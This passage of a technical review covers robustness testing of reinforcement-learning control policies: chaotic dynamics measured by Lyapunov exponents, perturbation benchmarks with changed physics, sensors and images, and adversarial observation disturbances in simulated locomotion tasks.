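If one update in ten can halve the return, a training run's score depends partly on which update came last. Some of the spread between runs of the same algorithm may therefore reflect when training stopped rather than how well each run learned.

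### Looking for a quieter neighbourhood

A fragile policy's weights are often close to those of a more robust policy. Rahn and colleagues took pairs of policies with similar returns but different tails and blended their weights in varying proportions. Blends of two policies from the same training run usually kept about the same return, even when the policies were more than 100,000 training steps apart, but many blends of policies from different runs had much lower returns.

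This suggested that training could be steered towards the sturdier policies. Rahn and colleagues computed each TD3 update as usual, then simulated the returns that further updates would lead to. If the average of the worst tenth of those returns had dropped too far, they rejected the update. After 40 training steps, this had reduced the left-tail probability more than ordinary TD3 had. The drawback is the extra computation, since deciding whether to accept each update requires simulating many slightly different policies.

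Copying a policy's actions into a new network did not make it less fragile on average. On Walker2D, the correlation between the originals and their copies was 0.97 for mean return but only 0.22 for left-tail probability. Two networks can therefore walk about equally well but differ greatly in how fragile they are.

Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer (2026), in *Moments Matter*, tried a cheaper method. They had PPO predict the whole distribution of future reward instead of only its average, and penalised predictions with high kurtosis, which means heavy tails. They also tested the rejection rule, this time with PPO, and measured the standard deviation of the returns after one update:

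| | Ant | Half Cheetah | Hopper | Walker2D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 106 | 265 | 234 | 799 |
| PPO with the rejection rule | 89 | 370 | 207 | 643 |
| PPO with the kurtosis penalty | 77 | 413 | 58 | 196 |

Both methods narrowed the spread on three tasks and widened it on Half Cheetah. Jabs and colleagues think this is because PPO's reward predictions already track the real returns well on Half Cheetah (correlation 0.74) and poorly on Walker2D (0.20). That can't be the whole explanation, because Ant and Hopper had nearly the same correlation (0.49 and 0.50), yet the penalty cut the spread by 27% on Ant and 75% on Hopper.

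There is also some support for the idea that a smooth landscape helps against other disturbances. Lee and Yoon (2025), in *Flat Reward in Policy Parameter Space Implies Robust Reinforcement Learning*, found that policies in flatter parts of the landscape coped better with altered actions, altered physics and altered rewards. *SHAPO* (2026) applies the same principle to safe exploration, meaning trial and error that avoids dangerous behaviour. It replaces the usual objective with

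maximise over π: the minimum of L(π̃) over all policies π̃ close to π

where L is the quantity that training is meant to increase. In practice, the algorithm first finds a small change to the weights that does a lot of harm. It then works out which update would improve that worse policy, and applies the update to the original one.

### Two starting states 0.0001 apart

Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, changed the starting state rather than the weights. They used seven DMC tasks: moving a point mass to a target; the two cart-pole tasks; standing, walking and running for the two-legged walker; and running for the cheetah. They trained SAC, TD3 and DreamerV3 three times each on every task. DreamerV3 learns a model of the task and trains its policy on futures that the model predicts.

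They then moved the starting state by 0.0001 and followed the original and the shifted trajectory. The maximal Lyapunov exponent, λ, is the average exponential rate at which two such trajectories separate. If the gap between them is d₀ at the start and d(t) after t steps, then

λ = lim (t → ∞) lim (d₀ → 0) (1/t) · ln( d(t) / d₀ )

As long as the gap stays small, it is roughly d₀ · e^(λt). With λ measured per step, a gap of 0.0001 develops like this:

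| Steps | λ = −0.05 | λ = 0.05 | λ = 0.16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 20 | 0.00004 | 0.0003 | 0.0025 |
| 50 | 0.000008 | 0.0012 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 0.0000007 | 0.015 | too large for the formula |

The two trajectories merge when λ is negative, but when it is positive, even a much better measurement of the starting state does little to extend a forecast. At λ = 0.16, measuring that state 1,000 times more accurately adds only ln(1,000) / 0.16, or about 43 steps. *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes 1/λ, the Lyapunov time, as the horizon beyond which predictions become effectively meaningless. Here that is about six steps, although forecasts can stay useful for longer if the starting measurement is very accurate.

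A real gap can't grow forever, because a body's joints and speeds have limits. Young and Pugeault therefore measured how much the gap had grown every ten steps, then shrank it back to its original size. They averaged the logarithms of these growth factors over 1,000 steps. They did this in as many directions as the state has dimensions, which gives one exponent per dimension.

The sum of all the Lyapunov exponents shows whether a small cloud of starting states grows or shrinks in volume. If the largest exponent is positive but the sum is negative, the system is chaotic. Nearby trajectories separate quickly but stay within a limited region.

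| Sign of the maximal exponent | Point mass and cart-pole | Walker and cheetah |
|---|---|---|
| SAC and TD3 | negative | positive |
| DreamerV3 | positive, but small | positive |
| No actions at all | zero | zero |

Whenever a trained policy produced a positive exponent, the sum of the exponents was negative, so these systems were chaotic in this sense. The exponent was zero when the motors did nothing, so the chaos came from the policies and not from the bodies alone.

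Young and Pugeault attribute the stable cases to the cart-pole reward, which is highest when the system stays at one fixed point, so a good policy keeps returning there. A walker's reward leaves more freedom, because many different leg movements produce the same height, posture and speed. But the reward can't be the only cause, because DreamerV3 trained on the same cart-pole rewards as SAC and still produced chaotic motion.

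The reward can also diverge. In one example, a SAC policy controlled a walker from starting positions that differed only in the torso's angle, by 0.0005 degrees either way. After about 50 steps the trajectories separated clearly, and the total returns were far apart. When Young and Pugeault varied the size of the disturbance in a fixed direction, the return rose and fell sharply, with good and bad episodes starting from almost the same position.

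### How growing gaps make the landscape rough

Chaos also helps to explain the rough landscape of Rahn and colleagues. A tiny change to the weights causes a tiny change in the motion, which then grows like e^(λt). Learning algorithms usually weight the reward at step t by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. The effect on the weighted return at step t is therefore at most proportional to

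e^(λt) · γᵗ = e^((λ + ln γ)t)

If λ is smaller than −ln γ, the discounted effect of the change shrinks over time, and the total effect stays proportional to the original change. If λ is larger, the later effects dominate. Wang, Herbert and Gao (2023) proved in *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization* that −ln γ is the dividing line for systems whose physics and rewards have no sudden jumps. When λ is above that line, the landscape can be a fractal, which stays rough however far one zooms in. Rahn and colleagues saw something similar when they magnified a rough patch of Hopper's landscape twice and found the same general shape each time.

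With a common discount factor, γ = 0.99, the dividing line is λ = 0.01. When λ is larger, a change of size δ in the weights can alter the weighted return by at most a constant times δ^α, where α = −ln γ / λ. For DreamerV3 on the "walk" task, λ was 0.161, so α was about 0.06. Halving the upper limit would then require a change about 70,000 times smaller. Because this is only an upper limit, it does not imply that every small change is harmful.

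### Training against divergence

Young and Pugeault also tried to make DreamerV3 less chaotic. Its learned model is partly random, so it predicts slightly different futures from the same state. During training they sampled three futures, each 15 steps long, and penalised the policy for the differences between them:

policy loss = usual DreamerV3 loss + Σ [variance of predicted states + variance of the model's internal states]

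The sum runs over the 15 steps. A policy now does best if it earns a high reward and keeps the predicted futures close together.

| Task | Return without → with penalty | Exponent without → with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Point mass | 870 → 881 | 0.033 → −0.028 |
| Cart-pole balance | 979 → 971 | 0.025 → 0.023 |
| Cart-pole swingup | 781 → 866 | 0.015 → 0.024 |
| Walker stand | 973 → 962 | 0.169 → 0.065 |
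| Walker walk | 949 → 951 | 0.161 → 0.141 |
| Walker run | 646 → 698 | 0.135 → 0.111 |
| Cheetah run | 738 → 675 | 0.034 → 0.028 |

The penalty reduced return only slightly overall. It lowered the exponent on six of the seven tasks, but only the point mass stopped being chaotic. The walker's exponents stayed far above 0.01, so its return landscape was probably still not smooth.

To test noise tolerance, Young and Pugeault trained policies without noise, then added random errors with a standard deviation of up to 1 to every observation. The penalised version clearly did better than ordinary DreamerV3 on four of the six tasks: both cart-pole tasks, and walking and running for the walker. It did about as well as ordinary DreamerV3 on the walker's "stand" task and on the cheetah.

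These gains don't match the changes in the exponents. The walker's "stand" task had the largest drop in the exponent but no clear gain in noise tolerance. On cart-pole swingup, noise tolerance improved even though the exponent rose. The penalty may help for another reason, for example by keeping the policy away from states that the model predicts poorly. With only three training runs per task, some of these differences could also be due to chance.

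A later method reduced chaos much more. In *GIFT* (2026), Young and Pugeault first train a policy normally on the GPU version of DMC. They run it from 128 starting states, pick the run with the highest return, and then continue training with a new reward that ignores the original task:

reward = 1 / ((κ · distance to target)² + 1)

The algorithm sets the target by finding the point on the chosen run closest to the current observation and taking the next point. κ controls how quickly the reward falls with distance. The policy therefore learns to return to the chosen run from wherever it is and to move along it at the same pace.

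| Policy and task | Return before → after | Exponent before → after |
|---|---|---|
| SAC, humanoid walk | 920 → 940 | 0.192 → 0.003 |
| SAC, humanoid run | 282 → 346 | 0.206 → 0.004 |
| SAC, walker run | 759 → 735 | 0.084 → 0.011 |
| PPO, walker walk | 961 → 904 | 0.046 → 0.053 |
| PPO, humanoid stand | 84 → 13 | 0.012 → 0.004 |
| PPO, humanoid walk | 28 → 4 | 0.012 → 0.005 |

For SAC on humanoid "walk", a small gap would grow 10,000-fold in about 48 steps before the extra training. Afterwards, the same growth would take about 2,700 steps, far longer than an episode.

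Young and Pugeault attribute the SAC humanoids' higher returns to fewer falls, and they show a starting position from which the original policy fell and the new one stayed upright. But I would expect imitating a successful run to reduce falls somewhat even if divergence doesn't matter.

The returns are also interquartile means, so they would hardly change if falls became rarer than they already were. Counting falls before and after the extra training would show whether they did, but the study doesn't report these counts.

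### Does chaos mean danger?

Young and Pugeault argue that chaotic policies are unsuitable for real machines because nobody can guarantee their long-term behaviour. That is a fair objection where an operator needs exact predictions. Whether a chaotic policy also falls more often is a separate question, and the PPO results in the table above are a reason not to assume that it does. With a return of 28 on "walk", the PPO humanoid can hardly have stayed on its feet, yet its exponent was about a sixteenth of that of the SAC policy, which scored 920. A low exponent can simply mean that the humanoid is lying on the floor, where its motion is easy to predict. The extra training lowered PPO's exponent further, and its return dropped to 4.

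The opposite occurred on cart-pole balance, where DreamerV3's exponent was positive, but the exponent of its reward was negative and its mean return was 979. The exact motion of the cart and pole was unpredictable, but it stayed within a region where the reward was high.

A small change in slope can also cause a passive dynamic walker, a simple pair of legs that walks down a gentle slope without motors, to fail. *Do horizontal propulsive forces influence the nonlinear structure of locomotion?* (Kurz and Stergiou, 2007) describes a simulated walker whose gait is chaotic on slopes between 0.01839 and 0.0189 radians (about 1.05 to 1.08 degrees). It could still walk despite the chaos, and the researchers analysed its gait over 3,000 footfalls, but above 0.019 radians it has no stable gait. Since chaos appears in this walker just before stable walking becomes impossible, an engineer who saw chaos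 develop as the slope increased would have good reason to be careful.

Su and Dingwell (2007), in *Dynamic stability of passive dynamic walking on an irregular surface*, tested the link with falling more directly. They made the ground under a similar model increasingly uneven, which brought it closer to falling, and simulated ten walks of 300 strides at each of six levels of unevenness. As the risk of falling increased, the short-term rate of divergence rose steadily, but the long-term rate did not change. The model never fell in these walks, even though small disturbances grew, because larger ones shrank again. An exponent describes only what happens to very small disturbances, so it does not capture this recovery.

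Jin, Kistemaker and colleagues (2021) distinguish stability, the response to an infinitely small disturbance, from robustness, the largest disturbance a walker survives, in *The validation of new phase-dependent gait stability measures*. They simulated hundreds of versions of a walker with rounded feet and measured the largest step or push each could take without falling. The short-term exponent correlated poorly with this limit. An earlier study of a different walker had found a good correlation, so the correlation seems to depend on the model and on which of its properties the researchers vary.

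Evidence from people is mixed too. *Assessing the stability of human locomotion* (Bruijn, Meijer and colleagues, 2013) reviews the measures used to predict falls. It finds good support for the short-term exponent, which covers roughly the first stride after a disturbance, and poor support for the long-term one, which covers the fourth to the tenth. According to Jin and colleagues, the exponent distinguishes people who fall from people who don't with 80% accuracy at best, so it has some value as a warning sign but can't replace a count of falls.

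A policy's failure probability depends on how often its motion reaches a state from which it can't recover. Two chaotic gaits can have the same exponent even if one stays well clear of such states and the other sometimes enters them. In the second gait, a tilt of 0.0005 degrees may determine whether a particular episode ends in a fall, while the proportion of episodes that end in one stays about the same. *Predicting the mean first passage time (MFPT) to reach any state* uses a quantity closer to what an operator needs, the average time before a walker first reaches a given state, such as a fall.

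The main problem chaos creates for a tester is that a successful run from one starting position is weak evidence about a start that differs only in the fifth decimal place. The zero-failure bound still holds for randomly chosen episodes, and is the same whether the policy is chaotic or predictable, because the tester does not have to predict any of the episodes.

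## What happens when the physics, sensors or images are changed?

A failure probability holds only for the conditions the tester sampled. DMC's physics is fixed and its sensors are exact, so its tests don't cover a worn joint, a stuck sensor or a moving background. Several research groups have therefore built perturbation suites, which add changes of a stated kind and size to existing simulated tasks.

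### A surprise, or something to learn

The basic perturbation test has four steps:

1. Train a policy under one set of conditions.
2. Pick one factor, such as the length of the cart-pole's pole.
3. Move it away from its normal value in stated steps, for example to 1.1, 1.3 and 1.5 times the normal length.
4. Run the policy for many episodes at each step, and plot the mean return or the success rate against the size of the change.

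Many published results come from a different experiment, in which the change is already present while the policy trains. In *Robust Gymnasium*, Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025) call a disturbance "post-training" if it appears only in the test and "in-training" if it appears in both training and test. If the change is a longer pole, the post-training test measures how well a trained policy balances a pole length it never trained on, while the in-training test measures whether the algorithm can learn to balance the longer pole. An algorithm could do well on the in-training test and still produce policies that fail when conditions change after training.

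Some disturbances, such as a late or corrupted reward, matter only during training, because a finished policy doesn't use the reward to choose its actions.

Gu and colleagues added random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.15 to either PPO's observations or its actions on Half Cheetah. Larger errors lowered the return in both tests, and the return fell faster when the policy had trained without added errors.

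### Preparing for the average or for the worst

An engineer who expects conditions to vary can train for that in two main ways. Let U be a stated set of environments, for example the same robot on floors with different friction, and let R(π, e) be the mean return of policy π in environment e. The robust objective is to

maximise over π: the minimum of R(π, e) over all e in U

Domain randomisation trains on many randomly varied versions of the simulator, so its objective is to

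maximise over π: the average of R(π, e) over e drawn at random from U

They can favour different policies. Here are invented mean returns for two policies on three floors:

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Normal friction | 990 | 810 |
| Half the friction | 970 | 800 |
| A quarter of the friction | 520 | 790 |
| Average | 827 | 800 |
| Lowest | 520 | 790 |

Domain randomisation favours policy A and the robust objective favours policy B. If the engineer decides that a quarter of the normal friction is too unlikely to matter and removes that floor from the set, A scores better by both criteria. Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019), in *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, present both worst-case and average performance as measures of a policy, and note that the experimenter has to decide which factors to vary. They also warn that policies trained for the worst case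 tend to be overly conservative. Policy B gives up about 170 points on the two likelier floors to gain 270 on the third.

The robust objective takes the worst case over environments, but R(π, e) is still a mean over episodes in each environment, so rare falls hardly affect it.

### Longer legs and stronger gravity

In *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020) built the Real-World RL Suite, which adds delays, noise, faulty sensors, changing physics and safety limits to eight DMC tasks, separately or together. They tested two strong algorithms of the time, D4PG and DMPO, on cart-pole swingup and on walking for the two-legged walker, a four-legged robot and the humanoid. They trained each algorithm five times per task, for 30,000 episodes.

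The study tested finished policies only under changed physics. It took D4PG policies trained on the normal bodies and changed one property at a time, such as the length of a pole, thigh or shin, ground friction, joint damping or the size of the humanoid's head. Many of these changes made the policy fail completely.

They then varied the physics during training, with a new value in each episode. In one version they drew the values evenly from a range. In the other, the value drifted upwards until it reached the top of the range and then jumped back to the bottom, like a part that wears out until someone replaces it. Wider ranges slowed learning on all four tasks. The ranges came in four levels:

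| Level | Pole length (normally 1.0) | Walker's thigh (0.225) | Four-legged robot's shin (0.25) | Humanoid's joint damping (0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9–1.1 | 0.225–0.25 | 0.25–0.3 | 0.6–0.8 |
| 2 | 0.7–1.7 | 0.225–0.4 | 0.25–0.8 | 0.5–0.9 |
| 3 | 0.5–2.3 | 0.15–0.55 | 0.25–1.4 | 0.4–1.0 |
| 4 | 0.3–3.0 | 0.1–0.7 | 0.25–2.0 | 0.1–1.2 |

The levels are not comparable between tasks. Level 1 changes the pole by at most 10%, but it gives the humanoid's joints six to eight times their normal damping, if the listed normal value is right. The humanoid's normal body doesn't appear until level 4. Wear would not make a shin eight times its normal length, so failure on it isn't much of a weakness in a policy.

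Gu and colleagues made large changes too. In one experiment, the four-legged Ant trained in varying wind and under gravity that ranged from normal to twice normal strength. In another, the Hopper's torso and foot changed length by about a quarter in either direction. They tested OMPO, an algorithm designed for changing physics, and it still did significantly worse than in a constant environment.

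### Late actions, noisy readings and stuck sensors

The Real-World RL Suite can delay actions, observations or rewards by a set number of steps. Action and observation delays of up to 20 steps did similar damage, which makes sense because the policy acts on old information in both cases. Reward delays did much less harm. On most tasks the return dropped significantly only when the delay reached about 100 steps, although the humanoid's return fell much sooner. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues suggest that the algorithms can still link a late reward to the action that earned it, and that this is harder with a body as complicated as the humanoid's.

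A sensor can also fail outright. In the suite, a stuck sensor keeps repeating its last value, and a dropped one sends zero. Both lowered the return significantly, but at low levels of failure stuck sensors were less of a problem than dropped ones. A reading from a few steps ago is usually still close to the true value, whereas a zero can look like a real reading of a very different posture.

The robot's body matters as well as its number of motors. When each action had to last for several steps, as it would with a slow computer, the four-legged robot coped better than the walker or the cart-pole, even though it has 12 motors, compared with the walker's six and the cart-pole's one. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues attribute this to its natural stability. A four-legged robot is less likely than a two-legged one to fall when a correction comes late.

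They also added up to 100 meaningless random readings to the observations. On every task except the humanoid, the algorithms learned to ignore them and reached their normal scores, at most a little more slowly.

It is hard to judge how severe a disturbance is from its number alone. An error of 0.1 in every reading is about 6 degrees for a joint angle but only 0.1 metres per second for forward speed, which hardly matters for a cheetah running at 8 metres per second. The suite's strongest action noise has a standard deviation of 2.3, which is more than the full width of the DMC action range, -1 to 1. At that level the policy has little control over what the motors do.

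### New colours, cameras and backgrounds

A policy that works from camera images can also fail when only the images change. *The Distracting Control Suite* (Stone, Ramirez and colleagues, 2021) leaves the physics of six DMC tasks unchanged but changes the colours of the objects, moves the camera and replaces the background with frames from real videos. In the "static" version these changes stay fixed during an episode, while in the "dynamic" version the camera drifts, the colours shift and the video plays.

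A number β between 0 and 1 sets the strength of the camera and colour changes. Each viewing angle can change by up to 90 degrees times β, so at β = 0.2 the camera can move or roll by up to 18 degrees. At that setting, its distance can vary between 0.9 and 1.3 times the usual distance. Each red, green and blue value can shift by up to a fraction β of the full range.

Stone and colleagues first tested finished policies that had trained on the normal images. The best methods lost half of their score at these points:

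| Change | Strength at which the score halves |
|---|---|
| Colour | β = 0.6 |
| Camera | β = 0.2 |
| Background | less than 10% of the new image blended into the old one |

The background result is the most striking because a 10% blend is faint and does not change the robot. The policies were always trained with the same background, so they did not learn that it was irrelevant.

Training with the changes present helped with some of them. QT-Opt+RAD, one of the better methods, trained with eight moving video backgrounds at full strength and kept 83% of its normal score on those same videos. With more training videos, scores on unseen videos rose at first and then levelled off. Training with altered cameras also helped, but training with altered colours made little difference.

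The proposed benchmark applies all three changes at once, in both training and test. The easy level uses β = 0.1 and four videos, and the medium level uses β = 0.2 and eight. These are mean returns over the six tasks after 500,000 steps:

| Method | No changes | Easy, static | Easy, dynamic | Medium, static | Medium, dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC+RAD | 836 | 182 | 270 | 113 | 89 |
| SAC+DrQ | 808 | 166 | 199 | 126 | 89 |
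| QT-Opt+RAD | 820 | 317 | 343 | 165 | 103 |
| QT-Opt+DrQ | 801 | 299 | 265 | 170 | 102 |

QT-Opt is another learning algorithm. RAD and DrQ are two ways of cropping the images at random during training, and all of these methods need such cropping to do well.

Stone and colleagues also trained policies with the camera facing backwards, so that the images showed nothing useful. In the medium dynamic setting, the normal methods scored barely higher than these blind policies. A policy can earn most of the mean score of about 100 there without seeing the robot, so that score does not represent a tenth of the skill behind a score of 1,000.

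The ranking of the methods changed as well. The four scored nearly the same on normal images, but QT-Opt+RAD beat SAC+RAD by 135 points in the easy static setting. But when Stone and colleagues changed only the colours for already trained policies, the SAC methods tolerated the change better. The ranking on the standard tasks predicted neither result. All these scores are for methods from 2021, and newer ones may do considerably better.

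### Several changes at once

Stone and colleagues compared the benchmark scores with what separate tests would predict. If three changes acted independently and each left a certain fraction of the score, all three together should leave about the product of the fractions. In the dynamic setting, they left much less:

| | Camera | Colour | Background | Product | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
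| SAC+RAD, easy | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| SAC+RAD, medium | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| QT-Opt+RAD, easy | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.42 |
| QT-Opt+RAD, medium | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.13 |

The same held for every method and difficulty level compared. The real effect is probably stronger than it appears in the table, because the combined scores can't fall much below the points that even a blind policy earns.

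Dulac-Arnold and colleagues found a similar pattern with physical disturbances. They combined everything except the safety limits and chose the easy settings so that each disturbance alone left the algorithms close to their best score. At the easy level, observations and actions each arrive three steps late, so the motors respond to information six steps old, and rewards arrive ten steps late. Observations and actions carry noise of 0.1, each sensor has a 1% chance of sticking or dropping out for a step, and the physics varies at level 1. At the hard level, the information is 18 steps old, the noise is ten times as large, and sensors fail for ten steps at a time.

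| Mean return | Cart-pole swingup | Walker | Four-legged robot | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4PG, no disturbance | 860 | 983 | 999 | 934 |
| D4PG, easy | 482 | 514 | 788 | 103 |
| D4PG, medium | 175 | 75 | 268 | 1.3 |
| D4PG, hard | 108 | 60 | 281 | 1.3 |
| DMPO, no disturbance | 859 | 978 | 998 | 788 |
| DMPO, easy | 464 | 474 | 568 | 1.3 |
| DMPO, medium | 156 | 65 | 180 | 1.3 |
| DMPO, hard | 138 | 63 | 145 | 1.4 |

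Even with the easy combination, D4PG lost 44% of its return on the cart-pole, 48% on the walker, 21% on the four-legged robot and 89% on the humanoid. The humanoid's remaining return of 103 is lower than the roughly 167 it would get by standing still. A return of 1.3 means the humanoid spent practically the whole episode on the floor.

These policies were trained with the disturbances present, so the table shows how hard the combined tasks are to learn. It doesn't show how a D4PG policy that was already trained would perform if all of the disturbances appeared at once, though I would be surprised if that policy did better.

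On the undisturbed four-legged task, the two algorithms scored within a point of each other. At the easy level they were 220 points apart, but DMPO's standard deviation was 211, so five training runs are not enough to be sure of the gap. To compare robustness, a tester can't rely on tasks where every method already scores 998.

### Does tolerance of one change carry over to another?

*MSK-Bench*, published in September 2026, has the most direct evidence on this question. Ou, Zhang and colleagues simulated a human body in MuJoCo that moves using 416 muscles instead of motors. They trained four algorithms on 22 tasks, including standing, running, climbing stairs and opening a door. They then added noise to the muscle commands or the observations, or randomly changed the force of the muscles, testing each change at five strengths starting from zero.

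Their robustness score is the area under the curve of success rate against strength, scaled so that a policy that always succeeds gets 100. For five equally spaced strengths with success rates s₀ to s₄, this is

area = (s₀/2 + s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄/2) / 4

| | DynSyn-SAC | DepRL | SAC | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate, ordinary test (%) | 52.0 | 48.4 | 12.8 | 3.4 |
| Area, noisy muscle commands | 46.7 | 53.1 | 15.4 | 3.1 |
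| Area, noisy observations | 43.4 | 38.1 | 4.3 | 3.4 |
| Area, altered muscle force | 34.8 | 39.8 | 14.5 | 2.9 |

DynSyn-SAC, a version of SAC that adds structure to the muscle commands, had the highest success rate without disturbances and was the most robust to noisy observations. DepRL, which explores more effectively, was more robust to noisy commands and altered muscles. Plain SAC had a modest success rate that changed little under noisy commands and altered muscles but fell by more than half when the observations were noisy.

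The area combines how often a policy succeeds with how quickly its success rate falls as the strength increases, which a user may want to measure separately. A policy that succeeds half the time at every strength has an area of 50, and so does one whose success rate falls steadily from 100% to zero. DepRL's area of 53.1 is higher than its ordinary success rate, possibly because the ordinary test left the training noise on.

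Ou and colleagues also let a language model adjust DepRL's reward weights during training, while keeping the algorithm, network and training budget the same. Compared with training on fixed weights, this helped the simulated body stay up longer when its muscles changed a lot, but it fell sooner when commands and observations were noisy, so changing the reward alone improved one kind of tolerance and reduced another.

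Gu and colleagues found a similar result with PCRPO, an algorithm that trains under safety constraints. It scored higher on the two-legged Walker2D when they disturbed its actions or its safety signal during training than when they left both alone, but lower when they disturbed its observations. Moderate disturbance can help a policy learn, but whether it does seems to depend on what is disturbed.

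Tolerating changes on one task is also weak evidence that a controller will tolerate them on another. Ou and colleagues compared MuscleMimic, a controller that imitates recorded human movement, with DepRL while altering the muscles. MuscleMimic generally did better at standing, jumping, walking and running. It never succeeded on stairs, even with the muscles at normal strength, while DepRL sometimes did.

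### Falls and broken limits

Most of these curves plot mean return, which can hide rare failures here too. The walking policy from earlier, with a mean return of 950 − 900p, might fall once in 1,000 episodes on a normal floor and once in 50 on a slippery one. Falls are 20 times as common on the slippery floor, but the curve only drops from 949 to 932, so a tester could easily mistake the policy for a robust one.

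The Real-World RL Suite is more useful because it can count broken safety limits separately from the return. On the cart-pole, it checks the cart's position, its acceleration and how fast the pole swings when nearly upright. On the humanoid, it checks joint angles and speeds, whether the torso is upright, the force on each foot, and the force on the head and torso, which can reveal a dangerous fall. A single setting makes all the limits stricter or looser.

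D4PG and DMPO did not account for the limits when trained on the ordinary reward, and they violated stricter limits more often. On cart-pole swingup, the violations were concentrated in the part of the episode where the cart swings back and forth, which an average over the whole episode would not show.

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues also tried a reward that includes the limits:

reward = (1 − α) × task reward + α × number of limits kept

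As α increased, the policies soon began to stay within the limits, but beyond some point they did so at the expense of the task. This is unsurprising, since a cart that never moves stays within all three of its limits. α has to be high enough to discourage violations but low enough that doing the task still yields a higher return than doing nothing, and the right value probably differs between tasks.

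The success rates in *MSK-Bench* are also closer to what an operator needs than a mean return, because an episode counts only if the body completes the task, stays upright and meets the safety conditions. But in the comparison of reward weights, each point on the curves averages only 50 test runs. If none of those runs ended in a fall, the zero-failure bound on the failure probability would be 5.8%. Lowering that bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 episodes without a fall per point, or 45,000 to test one policy on one task with three disturbances at five strengths each.

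## What do worst-case disturbances reveal that random ones miss?

Random noise shows how a policy copes with typical errors. A policy may handle nearly all of them and still fail when the errors form one particular pattern, which a random test can easily miss. An adversarial disturbance is the most harmful of all changes up to a stated size. If δ stands for all the errors that a tester adds to the readings during an episode, and ε is the largest error allowed in any one reading, then

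worst-case return = the minimum of R(π, δ) over every δ whose entries lie between −ε and ε

where R(π, δ) is the mean return of policy π under those errors. The search for rare falls tried only starting poses that occur in normal use, but a worst-case search may choose errors that would practically never arise by chance.

### Why chosen errors add up

Take a policy that balances a pole with two sensors, one for the tilt (x₁) and one for how fast the tilt is changing (x₂). It sets its motor to

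u = 3x₁ + 4x₂

Suppose each sensor is off by 0.1, in either direction:

| Error in x₁ | Error in x₂ | Change in the motor command |
|---|---|---|
| +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.7 |
| +0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| −0.1 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.7 |

If the signs are random, the average change is zero, and half the time the two errors nearly cancel. A tester who knows the weights 3 and 4 can choose the first row at every step. Over 50 steps, the random changes typically add up to about 3.5 in one direction or the other, while the chosen ones add up to 35.

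The gap grows with the number of sensors. For weights w₁ to wₙ,

largest change = ε · (|w₁| + … + |wₙ|)

typical random change = ε · √(w₁² + … + wₙ²)

With equal weights, the first is √n times the second, or about 8 times for the 67 readings of DMC's humanoid and about 111 for the 12,288 numbers in a 64-by-64-pixel colour image.

A neural network is not linear, but Huang, Papernot and colleagues point out in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017) that networks often behave almost linearly over surprisingly large ranges. The network's slopes at the current reading then take the place of the weights 3 and 4.

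The largest change in the action is not always the most harmful, because a wrong motor command may matter much less in mid-stride than at touchdown. Some searches therefore look for errors that lower the predicted future reward, and others train an adversary over whole episodes. None of them is certain to find the lowest reward that a disturbance could cause.

### Sensors, motors and surroundings

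A tester can disturb three different things:

| Disturbed | Still correct | Real counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | The body's true state and the motors | A miscalibrated sensor |
| Actions | The readings and the policy's choice | A motor that pushes too hard or too weakly |
| Physical state | The readings and the motors | A push, or an object in an unusual place |

*Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) tested disturbances to observations, actions and physics, and called changed physics the most realistic risk of the three.

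The tests also differ in what the tester needs. Computing a network's slopes requires its weights. A search over actions can in principle work without them, because the tester can treat the policy as part of the simulator and learn by trial and error which disturbances lower the return. A search over physical states requires a simulator that the tester can reset.

Huang and colleagues compared disturbances computed with full and partial knowledge of the policy. They trained policies on images from four Atari games and then disturbed the images. In many cases, changing each pixel by at most 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than one brightness level in an ordinary image file, cut the score by half or more. Disturbances computed on a different policy for the same game did less damage, but still lowered the score significantly in most games.

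In *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Control*, Weng and colleagues (2020) extended such tests to the cart-pole, fish, walker and humanoid. They learned a model of how each body moves and used it to choose the disturbances. These disturbances lowered the return and drove the bodies into unsafe states more effectively than disturbances found without a model.

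### Five targets inside a Dreamer agent

The broadest recent test on DMC comes from Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *ARB4WM*, published in June. They tested four relatives of DreamerV3, all of which train on the predictions of a learned model. The agents work from camera images and differ mainly in how they learn to summarise an image:

- Dreamer learns to reconstruct the image from its summary.
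- R2-Dreamer learns summaries whose parts overlap as little as possible.
- Dreamer-InfoNCE learns to tell matching summaries and images from mismatched ones.
- Dreamer-Pro learns to sort images around a set of typical examples.

Each agent trained on ten DMC tasks and ten from MetaWorld, where a robot arm presses buttons, slides plates and opens windows. Without disturbances, the agents averaged between 859 and 943 on DMC and succeeded in at least 97% of MetaWorld episodes.

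At each step, a Dreamer agent combines the new image with its memory into an internal state, from which it chooses an action. Zhang and colleagues used the agents' weights to search for image changes that did one of five things:

- shift the distribution of actions away from the undisturbed one
- make the choice of action more random
- lower the agent's prediction of future reward
- push the internal state away from its undisturbed value
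- widen the gap between the state the agent expected and the one it infers from the image

Like Ou and colleagues, they calculated the area under the curve of score against disturbance size:

nAUC = area under the curve / (range of sizes × C)

C is 1,000 for DMC and 1 for MetaWorld. Zhang and colleagues call the measure "clean-normalized", but it divides by a fixed maximum and not by each agent's own undisturbed score. An agent that scores 859 without disturbances therefore can't get much above 0.859, however robust it is. These are the results for two of the agents:

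| Image disturbance | R2-Dreamer, DMC | Dreamer-InfoNCE, DMC | R2-Dreamer, MetaWorld | Dreamer-InfoNCE, MetaWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
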